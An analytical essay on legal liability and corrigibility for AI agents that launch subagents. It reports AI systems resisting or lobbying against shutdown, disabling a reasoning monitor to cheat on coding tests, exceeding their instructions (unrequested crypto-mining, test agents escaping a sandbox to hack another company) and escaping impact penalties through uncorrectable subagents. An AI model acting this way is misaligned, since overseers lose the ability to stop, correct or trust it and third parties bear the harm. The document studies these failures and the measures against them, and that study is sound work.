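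Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for a tort (a civil wrong) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A worker counts as an employee if the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. The scope of employment includes assigned work, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

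These rules are hard to apply to AIs. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control, and software does not. So the first AI is not an agent in the legal sense. If the firm pays the partner 100, it therefore has no manager to recover the money from. At best, the firm might have a claim against the AI's developer.

Vicarious liability also requires a tort by the employee, which an AI can't commit. A court that borrowed the rule would have to ask whether the deletion would have been negligent if a person had done it. The rule's limit to acts within the scope of employment is a bigger problem. Deleting files to lower the bill plainly serves the firm's purpose. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked, which looks like an independent course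 of conduct. If courts applied the employer rule literally, victims would have the least protection when an AI strays furthest from its instructions.

The rule's control requirement suits created agents better. The employer needs only a right to control the work, even if it can't exercise that right in practice. If a firm's AI launches a script that no one can stop, the firm arguably still had the right to stop it, so losing the power to do so would not remove its liability.

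Another question is whether the first AI had permission to launch subagents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an old common-law rule that an agent may not delegate without the principal's permission, except for purely mechanical acts. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to rely on. The paper says that the rule doesn't govern AIs, but that the reason for it may apply to them with greater force, because an AI can create subagents faster than any principal could review them.

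Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether AIs should be allowed to appoint people as subagents, and whether a subagent should report only to the AI that created it or also to the human principal. The second question matters in the storage example because the firm would probably have wanted to know that the cleaning agent was writing a nightly script, and the first AI may have stopped running by then.

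### Later acts that break the chain

A defendant can escape liability if someone else's free and deliberate act came between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* lists the conditions for this in English and American law. The later act must make a significant causal difference, and the defendant must not have supplied the motive for it. The later actor must act voluntarily, without coercion, and be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm or acting recklessly. They must also be a responsible agent, which excludes very young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

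The cleaning agent acted after the firm did, and its choice of method made a difference. But the firm's instruction gave the agent its motive, and it is hard to see how something that isn't a legal person could be a culpable, responsible agent. If courts apply these conditions to AIs, a created agent's decision can't break the chain of causation, and neither can a series of such decisions. A very long chain might still help the firm, because courts sometimes treat a cause's influence as fading with distance in time and space.

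People can break the chain of causation more easily. If a hacker altered the script to destroy the partner's records, the firm would have a good defence, unless it had been careless about that risk. If one of the partner's employees had carelessly switched off a backup, the chain would remain intact, because ordinary negligence isn't enough to break it, but the court might reduce the partner's compensation.

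Developers may argue that a user broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model, or getting round its safeguards. Krook would accept this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks. If it also covered simple ones, a developer could install weak safeguards and blame the users who defeated them.

These conditions also matter for proposals to hold AIs themselves responsible. If the law held the cleaning agent responsible, the firm could argue that the agent's decision was a free act that broke the chain of causation. The partner might then have a claim only against the agent, which has no money.

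### Foreseeing the kind of harm

A defendant in a negligence case can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. The House of Lords limited this argument in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a tent surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged 8 and 10, took a lamp into the tent. It fell into the manhole and broke, and the paraffin vapour exploded, severely burning the younger boy.

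The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords, then the highest court for such cases, reversed the decision. Lord Reid reasoned that a lamp is a known source of danger and that burns were a foreseeable kind of injury. It made no difference that the lamp had "behaved in an unpredictable way" or that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected. He would have decided differently if an unrelated event, such as a ceiling falling in, had caused the injury.

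Under this approach, the loss of the partner's records was a foreseeable kind of harm, even if the nightly script was not. The result would be less clear if the agent had lowered the bill by breaking into the storage provider's billing system, because a court might regard that as a different kind of harm.

Blycha and colleagues would probably count even the break-in as foreseeable. They argue that published incidents have put deployers (the people and firms that put an AI to use) on notice that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and can't serve as an excuse. Krook, however, thinks negligence is hard to apply to users because they can't always foresee what an autonomous agent will decide, although he expects this to change as the risks become common knowledge.

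For familiar harms such as lost files, *Hughes* supports Blycha and colleagues. Krook's doubt is stronger for general-purpose agents that can do almost anything. If the foreseeable kind of harm is defined as broadly as "something goes wrong", every harm qualifies and foreseeability no longer limits liability. The judges in *Hughes* also disagreed about how broadly to define a kind of harm. The Scottish courts saw an explosion as different in kind from a fire, while Lord Jenkins thought the distinction too fine.

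### What courts and legislatures have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on an airline chatbot's wrong answer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, as Blycha and colleagues note. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to accept the argument.

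*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that employers use to screen job applicants. On 12 July 2024, a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday, the software's supplier, had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software, so the ruling extends responsibility to a business that performs a delegated task. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. The case did not involve one AI launching another.

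California has since dealt with the airline's argument by statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the law, as copied in AGORA's database (*California AB 316*, 2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 removes one defense but does not make defendants automatically liable. They can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The Act also leaves in place California's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in its analysis of the bill.

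AB 316's wording may be difficult to apply to created agents. The firm might argue that the cleaning agent's choice of a nightly script broke the chain of causation. AB 316 allows arguments about causation, but this one is close to saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which AB 316 forbids as a defence. If judges treated it as an ordinary causation argument, defendants could use the banned defence by presenting it as one. Courts would probably reject the argument, because the cleaning agent doesn't meet the usual conditions for an intervening act.

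The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products, including software, that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether a product is defective will consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it goes on the market.

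But the directive would not help the partner firm, because only individuals can claim and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. If the script had deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim against the first AI's developer. They would have to show that the AI was defective, perhaps because it launched file-deleting agents without any safeguard. A claim based on the script would be harder, since an AI wrote it for one firm's internal use and nobody put it on the market.

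A new case in California may help clarify when harm by AI agents is foreseeable. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If that is true, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen another incident.

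The suit is at an early stage and may not settle who has to compensate the victims of a created agent. The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance, and wants court orders, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. These claims concern OpenAI's own safeguards and public statements, so the state could win without a ruling that the agents' acts legally count as the company's.

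Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply is a poor argument against foreseeability, since a problem known to every lab is easier to foresee, but it might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. Krook explains that English courts can excuse a professional who followed accepted practice, but only if the practice withstands logical scrutiny.

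### Whose agent is it?

None of these decisions or statutes has a special rule for an AI that another AI creates. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) approaches the problem through promise theory, an account of cooperation between independent agents which holds that no agent can make a promise on another's behalf. Burgess infers that whoever receives something in a chain of services is responsible for accepting it. If a language model recommends deleting the records and an AI agent acts on the recommendation, the agent is responsible for that choice.

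Burgess treats the agent that coordinates the others as the focal point of responsibility and as a proxy for its designer's intentions. He gives the end user the "final responsibility" for using the whole chain, but elsewhere gives ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner. In the storage example, the firm is both user and owner, so most of the responsibility falls on it. But the designer, owner and user are often three different parties, and he accepts that an investigation may have to compromise between several of them.

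Burgess's principle works better for tracing decisions than for settling who pays. He relies partly on terms and conditions, through which users accept the risk of using a tool, but the partner never accepted any. His principle also makes a storage system responsible for allowing the access that an AI requests, which could shift blame towards the victim if the partner ran the system. In a footnote, he says that a cloned human is not the original's responsibility. If the same were true of AIs, an AI could avoid responsibility by copying itself and letting the copy do the work.

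Blycha and colleagues want to settle who is legally answerable before an agent acts. They call any agent that another AI creates a "replicant", whether it is a copy or a subagent with a different function. An AI and its replicants form a "collection", and every agent in it acts under authority from one responsible legal person. Each replicant would need its own entry in a register, linked to its creator's entry, from the moment it exists.

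The responsible person would decide in advance how many replicants an AI may create, for what purpose and through how many levels of delegation. No replicant could have wider permissions than its creator, and an AI could not approve its own replicants' requests. Contracts could also make the responsible person liable for replicants that the AI failed to register.

In the storage example, registration would have the same advantage as treating a creator and everything it launches as one group. The firm would be the responsible person for both the first AI and the cleaning agent, however many agents came between them. The nightly script might not count as a replicant, since it uses no AI to choose its actions, but the agent that wrote it would. With registration, the partner would know whom to approach, but a liability rule would still be needed to decide whether the firm has to pay when it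 was careful.

The scheme is also only a design, and its authors plan to test parts of it in simulations. They acknowledge that it can't stop someone from copying an openly available model onto outside hardware. Banks and other registered businesses could refuse to deal with such a copy, but that would not help a victim whose files the copy had already deleted.

Krook describes a different proposal, from Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, that would group a user's AI agents into an "algorithmic corporation", which could hold money, sign contracts and pay fines. This would give the partner something to sue. But a firm could put only 10 units into the corporation and let it cause a loss of 100. Lawmakers would need to require the corporation to have enough capital or insurance, or make the firm pay the rest.

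### When an AI hires people

Krook's main concern is crime. AI agents can already use platforms to pay people to do physical tasks. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. It hires people online to establish a company and organise meetings, possibly without any of them knowing what the scheme is.

Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through an unknowing person. Krook recounts the case of a man named Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who was an "innocent agent". When the planner is an AI, the same reasoning places responsibility on the AI, which nobody can prosecute. The user didn't intend a crime, and the developer may not have foreseen one.

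Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 possible outcomes. The party is clearly liable in 1 and not liable in 9, and in the other 10 liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence. These totals make the liability gap look wider than it is, because five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI itself, which can't be liable under present law. There is still a real gap in the pyramid scheme scenario if the hired people don't know what they're involved in and the user is innocent.

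The liability gap is narrower in civil law, where a careless user may have to pay for harm they didn't intend. Suppose the first AI hires a freelancer to delete old files by hand, and the freelancer doesn't know that the partner needs them. The freelancer's act would not break the chain of causation, because it wasn't seriously wrongful and the AI's payment motivated it, so the firm could still be liable if it had been careless.

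A firm usually wouldn't be vicariously liable for a freelancer its AI hires, because firms generally don't control how freelancers work. If courts extended employers' vicarious liability to cover AIs but not the freelancers they hire, a firm could reduce its liability by having its AI use freelancers instead of subagents.

### Strict liability for deployers

A rule of strict liability would make the deployer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Under negligence, the partner has to prove that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. The difference shows up in how much of the 100 the firm would have to pay. (The partner may also have a contract with the firm, which could settle the matter first.)

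| What happened | Firm pays under negligence | Firm pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The firm set no limits on the AIs and checked nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The firm took every reasonable precaution | 0 | 100 |
| The firm was careless, but the partner can't prove it | 0 | 100 |
| The firm was careless, and the court finds the partner 30% at fault for having no backup | 70 | 70, if the rule allows for the partner's fault |

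AB 316 only prevents the firm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so it does not change the amounts in the negligence column. If the developer had also been negligent, each company might be liable for the full loss. The law avoids the problem of responsibilities that add up to more than the loss by letting the partner collect the 100 from either company, but not 200 from the pair. The two companies could argue about how to share the 100.

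The best argument for strict liability is that carelessness is hard to prove when several agents made the decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching the cleaning agent carries a 10 percent chance of losing records worth 100. Reviewing the agent's plan would cost the firm 5 and reduce the chance to 2 percent. The review is worth its cost because it lowers the expected loss by 8, from 10 to 2.

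Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose 10 without the review and 5 + 2 = 7 with it, so it does the review. Under negligence, it also does the review if the partner can always prove carelessness, since it would otherwise expect to pay 10. But if the partner could prove carelessness only 40 percent of the time, the firm would skip the review, because its expected liability would be 4 and the review costs 5. Strict liability prevents the firm from gaining this advantage when nobody can reconstruct the chain of delegation. It also makes the firm, which benefits from the lower bill, bear the risk that remains after a careful review.

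Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for deployers as an open question. They warn that it could deter people from using AI agents at all unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk. An insurer would want to know how many agents an AI may create and what those agents can access, which the firm itself may not know. Strict liability also has little effect on a firm that can't pay. If a firm has only 20 units of assets and faces a 10 percent chance of a 100-unit judgement, its expected loss is only 2, so it again has no reason to spend 5 on the review. Compulsory insurance could help, but only once insurers are willing to sell it.

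Krook proposes strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where an AI causes large-scale harm to society. He compares users' liability to the British law on dangerous animals, under which a keeper can be liable without fault for an animal known to be dangerous. He admits this brings foreseeability back in, because a user may have had no reason to think a particular agent dangerous. He models developers' liability on the law on chemical pollution. He also raises the objection that developers have tried for years to prevent jailbreaks without success, so the threat of liability might not improve safety much.

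Some plaintiffs are already claiming strict liability in court. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general included it, along with negligence, in a suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). As a developer, OpenAI can change the model for everyone, whereas a deployer can usually change only the instructions and access it gives the model.

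The case for strict liability is stronger for a business that gives an AI wide access to other people's data than for someone who asks a consumer assistant to tidy a folder. The business can limit which agents the AI may launch, and it can bargain with the developer over who bears the risk. The person using the assistant may not know that it launches other agents. If one of those agents deletes a neighbour's files, the developer was much better placed than the user to prevent it.

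## Can an AI be required to create only agents that people can still correct?

An impact penalty and a liability rule are both based on the harm that created agents do. A designer could instead restrict which agents an AI may create. If the first AI could launch only agents that people can stop, nobody would have to predict on day 0 that the partner's records will disappear on day 30. But someone would still have to notice the problem and stop the script in time.

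### The 2015 requirement

In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky published five requirements for a corrigible AI with a shutdown button. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
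4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An AI that met every requirement except the fourth could still leave people without control. The firm would press the button, the first AI would stop, and the cleaning agent would carry on deleting files. The fourth requirement concerns only obedience to shutdown commands, though, so an agent that deletes the wrong files all day can still satisfy it.

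Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered did not meet the fourth requirement, and they called the whole problem wide open. Holtman's design was meant to meet all five requirements.

### Two assembly lines

Holtman simulates an AI that runs a car factory. It scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At some point people decide to end petrol production and press a button, after which each petrol car scores −2. Without lobbying, they press it after the sixth step, but the AI diverts some of its production into lobbying for a delay.

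To remove this incentive, Holtman compensates the AI at the moment of the press with

V_N − V_S,

where V_N is the reward it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button and V_S is the reward it can expect now. Its total is V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N, so it gains nothing by delaying the press, and the lobbying stops.

The compensation creates a problem when the AI can build subagents. In a second simulation, the AI can add an assembly line that makes only petrol cars and is run by a subagent. One version of the subagent stops when the AI signals it, and the other never stops. The two versions cost the same, and an AI with full compensation loses nothing after the button press, so it has no reason to prefer the version that stops.

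| Design | Does the AI lobby? | Which subagent does it build? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Yes | The one that stops |
| Full compensation | No | Either |
| Full compensation and an extra penalty | No | The one that stops |
| 90 percent compensation | A little | The one that stops |

The extra penalty is 10,000 points in any situation where an AI pursuing the after-press goal could not score at least 5 points. A production line that never stops makes 10 petrol cars per step. After the press, an AI would lose 20 points per step for those cars, so building the line triggers the penalty.

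This works only because the after-press goal gives petrol cars a negative score. Holtman points out that a subagent making petrol engines would escape the penalty, because the goal counts only finished cars. The storage example would have the same problem if the firm's after-press goal measured only the storage bill. A script that kept deleting the partner's records would not lower the score, so the first AI would have no reason to make the script stoppable.

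For such cases Holtman assumes that an advanced AI will usually be unsure which tasks it will face later, so it should prefer subagents it can stop and redirect. That seems plausible for an AI with an ordinary goal, but less so for one with an attainable utility penalty, since Armstrong's escape works by launching an agent that the creator can't command. Adding the penalty could therefore remove the incentive Holtman relies on.

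A designer could also penalise every unstoppable subagent directly, but would then have to define "subagent" and "stopped". Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the AI starts and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. After the stop button is pressed, the AI should presumably end the subsidy. It is much less clear that it should disband the club or stop the members from founding another with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point for deciding what counts as a subagent. The cleaning agent would then count and the club's members would not, although their engines could still end up in cars.

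The design also has to survive attempts to change it. Holtman's proof assumes that the AI keeps its reward function, but in one simulation a visitor offers the AI free petrol cars if it creates a successor without the compensation. The AI accepts an offer of six cars, and the successor starts lobbying. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the AI holds out for about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead the AI to devote heavy resources to protecting itself from remote dangers such as meteorites. It would also make the AI easier to blackmail, since the AI would give in to even an unconvincing threat to its reward function.

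### Making descendants inherit the same values

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi applies the requirement to the act of creating an agent. The model is a game of T rounds between an AI assistant and a person. In each round the assistant can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or shut itself down. One possible action is spawn(θ), which starts a new process that runs θ. θ can be a set of model weights, a prompt or ordinary source code, so both the cleaning agent and its nightly script would count.

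A corrigible assistant has to meet four conditions in every round before shutdown:

- It shuts down if either side chooses shutdown.
- It doesn't interfere with the off-switch or increase the expected loss of human control, compared with doing nothing.
- Every agent it spawns meets these first three conditions in all later rounds.
- Within these limits, it does its task as well as it can.

The third condition refers to itself, so it covers agents that the spawned agents launch. A creator can't avoid it by using intermediate agents to create others.

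To produce this behaviour, Nayebi has the assistant maximise a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅.

1. **Deference** is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or shutting itself down.
2. **Switch access** is a penalty for changing the probability that the off-switch works.
3. **Truthfulness** is +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true and −1 otherwise.
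4. **Low impact** is a version of the attainable utility penalty, with the stepwise inaction baseline that Armstrong's created agents escape.
5. **Task reward** measures how well the assistant does its job and lies between −B and B.

The weights fall from α₁ to α₅, with gaps large enough that the assistant can't make up for a serious breach by doing its task better. For example, acting without approval instead of waiting lowers the deference score by 2, which lowers the weighted total by 2α₁. The assistant could gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ through truthfulness, low impact and task reward. Nayebi therefore requires α₁ to be larger than α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

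An assistant in a one-round game with exact utilities and perfect planning always waits for approval. The first AI would have to propose the cleaning agent and let someone at the firm decide.

### Testing the bound

Real systems learn their utilities imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Nayebi's Theorem 3 limits the probability that such an assistant ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during the T rounds:

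P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)).

ε combines the errors in planning and in the learned utilities. C is large if the safety margins, which measure the gaps between the weights, are small. γ is the discount factor.

The sum in brackets grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, it is about 1,740, so the bound rules out certain failure only if ε × C is below 0.0006. The sum is large because the assistant discounts the future. A failure in the last of the 50 rounds counts for less than 1 percent as much as the same failure in the first, so an assistant that plans almost perfectly could still fail late in the game.

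The theorem doesn't apply at γ = 0.9. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One margin is smaller than α₄, which is the smallest of the first four weights and therefore less than a quarter of M. So the requirement can hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, which means γ is below 1/9. An AI with such a low γ would hardly plan ahead. The sum would exceed 10 after two rounds and 10⁴⁶ after 50.

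The theorem's other two guarantees are also weak. One concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). If no failure occurs in 50 rounds, the theorem still allows a 99 percent chance that the meter passes 0.9.

The other guarantee is that people do at least as well as they would by shutting the assistant down immediately. It depends on g, the lowest expected task reward at any point in a run without failures. The theorem guarantees this only if g is at least B, the highest possible task reward. So g would have to equal B, which means the assistant would have to do its task perfectly throughout. The permitted error is proportional to g − B, so it would then be zero.

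These weaknesses in the bound don't show that such an assistant would misbehave. Nayebi's bound for a single round is much better because it has no growing sum and guarantees a benefit for small enough errors whenever g is positive. The mathematics therefore gives some support for using these utilities in a single decision, such as whether to launch the cleaning agent, but very little for using them in an agent that runs for months.

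For created agents, the more important limitation is that the theorem assumes they inherit the five utilities. Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new agent receives them unchanged. The proof doesn't show that an assistant would choose a correctable subagent over an uncorrectable one, because the assistant never has that choice. An AI with command-line access does, since it can write a script with no utilities at all or call another company's model.

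The failure probability also covers only the assistant's own moves, so the overall risk grows with the number of descendants.

### Why nobody can check every descendant

If a new agent might not inherit corrigibility, someone could inspect it before it runs. Nayebi considers such inspections for agents whose values an attacker has overwritten, and proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions.

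The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose a checker could always determine whether an agent will ever ignore its off-switch. Someone could take any program P and build an agent that runs P, obeys its off-switch until P finishes, and ignores it afterward. Checking this agent would determine whether P finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

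The result rules out a checker that is right about every agent forever, but many particular agents are easy to check. For example, a twenty-line script that deletes files older than a year and then exits has no hidden behaviour. A firm could let its AIs launch only the kinds of agent it knows how to check. It would then sometimes refuse a harmless agent because nobody could show that it was harmless.

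Checking also becomes possible if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi proves that a randomised procedure can then check an agent in a reasonable amount of computing time, without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data. But an agent that obeys for 30 days and ignores its off-switch on day 31 would pass a 30-day check. The check also covers only the environment that the checker specifies, and if it works by sampling runs, it can miss rare failures. For example, 300 runs without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

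A designer could deal with the time limit by making permission expire. Holtman describes a shutdown button that works this way. An operations centre keeps sending the AI signed permission messages, and the AI treats their absence as a press of the button. If the nightly script needed a new message every 30 days, it would stop even if everyone had forgotten about it. For simple tools this may be more useful than any of the theorems, because nobody has to find the script to stop it. The permission check would have to run somewhere the script's creator can't alter, such as the storage provider's access system.

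### A penalty for building uncorrectable agents

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts with an arbitrary goal and changes the reward so that the AI accepts updates, including shutdown. The AI can refuse any update freely, so it has no reason to work to prevent one. For each action, it receives the reward that action would be expected to earn if the AI refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them.

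Suppose an AI is walking to a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. The direct route is worth 10 if it refuses the request. A detour to a button that blocks such requests is worth 9. Under the new reward, the direct route scores 10 if the AI refuses and 10 + δ if it accepts, while the detour scores at most 9 + δ. The AI therefore takes the direct route and accepts. It considers only the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to resist in order to protect later rewards.

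Hudson extends the method to "secondary agents", all the agents descended from the first one. The AI can refuse updates on their behalf too, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. Any action that creates an agent that isn't correctable incurs a penalty larger than the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes, so the AI never has a reason to take such an action if it has an alternative.

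This assumes that the designer already knows which actions create uncorrectable agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That list might cover an AI that trains its own successor, but it would miss both created agents in the storage example, because the first AI launches the cleaning agent without training anything and the cleaning agent only writes the script. Nayebi's result also shows that no program could compile a complete list for every possible agent. Listing the permitted agents and applying the penalty to everything else would avoid that problem but rule out a larger share of useful work.

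Hudson proves that the extended method doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. However, the proof compares the AI with one that already faces the penalty for creating uncorrectable agents, so it doesn't count the performance lost when an uncorrectable agent would have done the job better.

The experiments test whether an AI accepts updates to itself. In a small grid world, a shutdown tile sent a request 90 percent of the time. Agents trained with the new reward accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent of runs in the two versions where the tile was active, while agents trained in other ways accepted it in less than 10 percent. In a second grid world, agents picked fruit and could accept or refuse a change of goal. Agents trained with the new reward again came closest to the intended behaviour, although those given a large reward for accepting updates did almost as well.

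Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When allowed to disable the monitor and told to pass the tests, the models disabled it 73 percent of the time. When given the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 percent of the time, though they still tried to cheat in 92 percent of cases. The AIs in these experiments never created another agent, so the extension to secondary agents remains untested.

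### Exact copies

Thornley (2025) proposes making AIs neutral about how long they run. Such an AI has preferences between two courses of events only when both end in shutdown at the same time. It won't give up anything to change when it is shut down.

In Thornley's example, an AI that makes paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 percent chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10 percent chance of stopping late with 3. If it resists, it has a 10 percent chance of stopping early with none and a 90 percent chance of stopping late with 2. An AI that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. But a neutral AI allows shutdown, because it then has one more paperclip whether it stops early or late.

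In an online reply about subagents, Thornley conceded that making an AI neutral about when it is shut down doesn't by itself guarantee that its subagents will accept shutdown. If launching subagents helps with the task however long the AI runs, a neutral AI will launch them, and they might resist shutdown.

Thornley's main answer is that software is easy to copy exactly, and a copy of a neutral AI is also neutral. To build a capable agent that isn't neutral, the creator would probably have to set up a training process, and would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could watch for this kind of training more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Thornley adds that a neutral AI would not use extra resources to create agents secretly, since secrecy would help only by delaying its shutdown.

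The argument is strong for an AI that copies itself but weaker for other created agents, because an AI doesn't have to alter its own parameters to get a helper that lacks the property. The first AI could use an existing model from another developer, and the cleaning agent's script has no parameters to copy. Even an exact copy could behave differently with a new prompt if training had made the AI neutral only in familiar situations.

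Copies also inherit any faults. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, in results updated in October 2026, reports how four language models behaved after training for neutrality. The models could change the likely time of their shutdown by accepting some loss in the quality of their work. They did so in 66 to 93 percent of answers, compared with 86 to 98 percent for the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. Neutrality training reduced this behavior in all four models, but exact copies of them would still usually sacrifice quality to influence their shutdown. The tests did not involve created agents.

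Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutrality makes AIs less useful. In one example, an agent collecting coins has two moves but can press a button for three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, but a neutral one chooses at random between the shorter and longer runs, however many coins the longer run offers. This loss seems tolerable for a cleaning agent, since the firm can decide how long it should run. It would matter more for an AI that manages a project and has to judge for itself how much time the work needs.

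Thorstad also questions whether AIs that resist shutdown are likely enough to justify such burdens. He discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing them to comply cut the rate to 2 percent or less for two of the three, and to 72 percent for the third. These results are a reason for caution about burdensome restrictions on AIs that already obey. But people can also lose control of a created agent that doesn't resist. They may not know that the nightly script exists, or the only AI with permission to remove it may have shut down.

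Thornley describes another way people could lose control of an AI without it resisting them. In his example, an AI builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. He proposes having several ways to shut the AI down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance.

### Stopping an agent after the harm

A created agent can accept every correction and still do harm before anyone asks it to stop. Hudson acknowledges this, and Holtman's simulation contains a small example. The AI signals the second assembly line to stop only after people press the button, and the signal takes one step to arrive, so the line makes 10 more petrol cars.

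Correction helps less when the harm happens quickly. Suppose the nightly script deletes records worth 5 units each night, starting on day 30, and the firm notices and stops it after four nights. The partner loses 20 units instead of 100. If the script deletes everything on the first night, the partner loses 100 whether or not the firm can stop the script afterwards. A backup, or a delay before deletions become final, would protect the partner better than an off-switch.

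Restricting what an AI may create works best when the new agent's effects are hardest to predict. When an AI creates a general-purpose successor, nobody can list all the harm it might do over several years, but people can insist on being able to shut it down. The harm from a narrow agent is easier to predict, but if it can do all its damage in one night, people may not shut it down in time. An impact penalty is more useful for such an agent, provided the designer can block the ways around the penalty that Armstrong found.

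A designer could combine the two by requiring every created agent to be correctable and applying the penalty to the harm the agent might do before someone corrects it. With the slow script, the penalty would cover 20 units of harm. The lower bill is worth 40 to the first AI, so the penalty would prevent the launch only if μ were above 2. With the fast script, the penalty would cover the full 100 units and prevent the launch at any μ above 0.4. This gives the AI a reason to choose slower and more visible methods. As with other forecasts, someone other than the creator has to estimate how soon people would notice.

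It also matters who can correct the agent. In the storage example, the firm controls the off-switch and benefits from the lower bill. The partner, which bears the loss, cannot stop the script. Holtman recognises this conflict of interest and suggests that emergency services may need the power to stop some AIs without first asking their owners. For ordinary data losses, the partner's storage provider could have that power.

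## What do deployed AI systems do when they delegate, and what is recorded?

People can stop the nightly script in the storage example only if they know it is running. How products launch agents and what they log determine whether anyone can find the script and work out who started it.

### How products launch subagents

The trade publication Forkast compares three designs for delegation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives each subagent a separate context, so the subagent doesn't see its creator's whole conversation. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, favours passing a task from one agent to the next in sequence. OpenAI's Sol Ultra mode builds the division of labour into the model.

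A person can also write part of a subagent's instructions in advance. Rosa Del Mar's *Product Release And Access Change* (2026), a short news brief, reports that users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can define custom agents with their own instructions and a chosen model. Users can then name these agents in a prompt, so that one reproduces a bug, another traces the code and another writes the fix.

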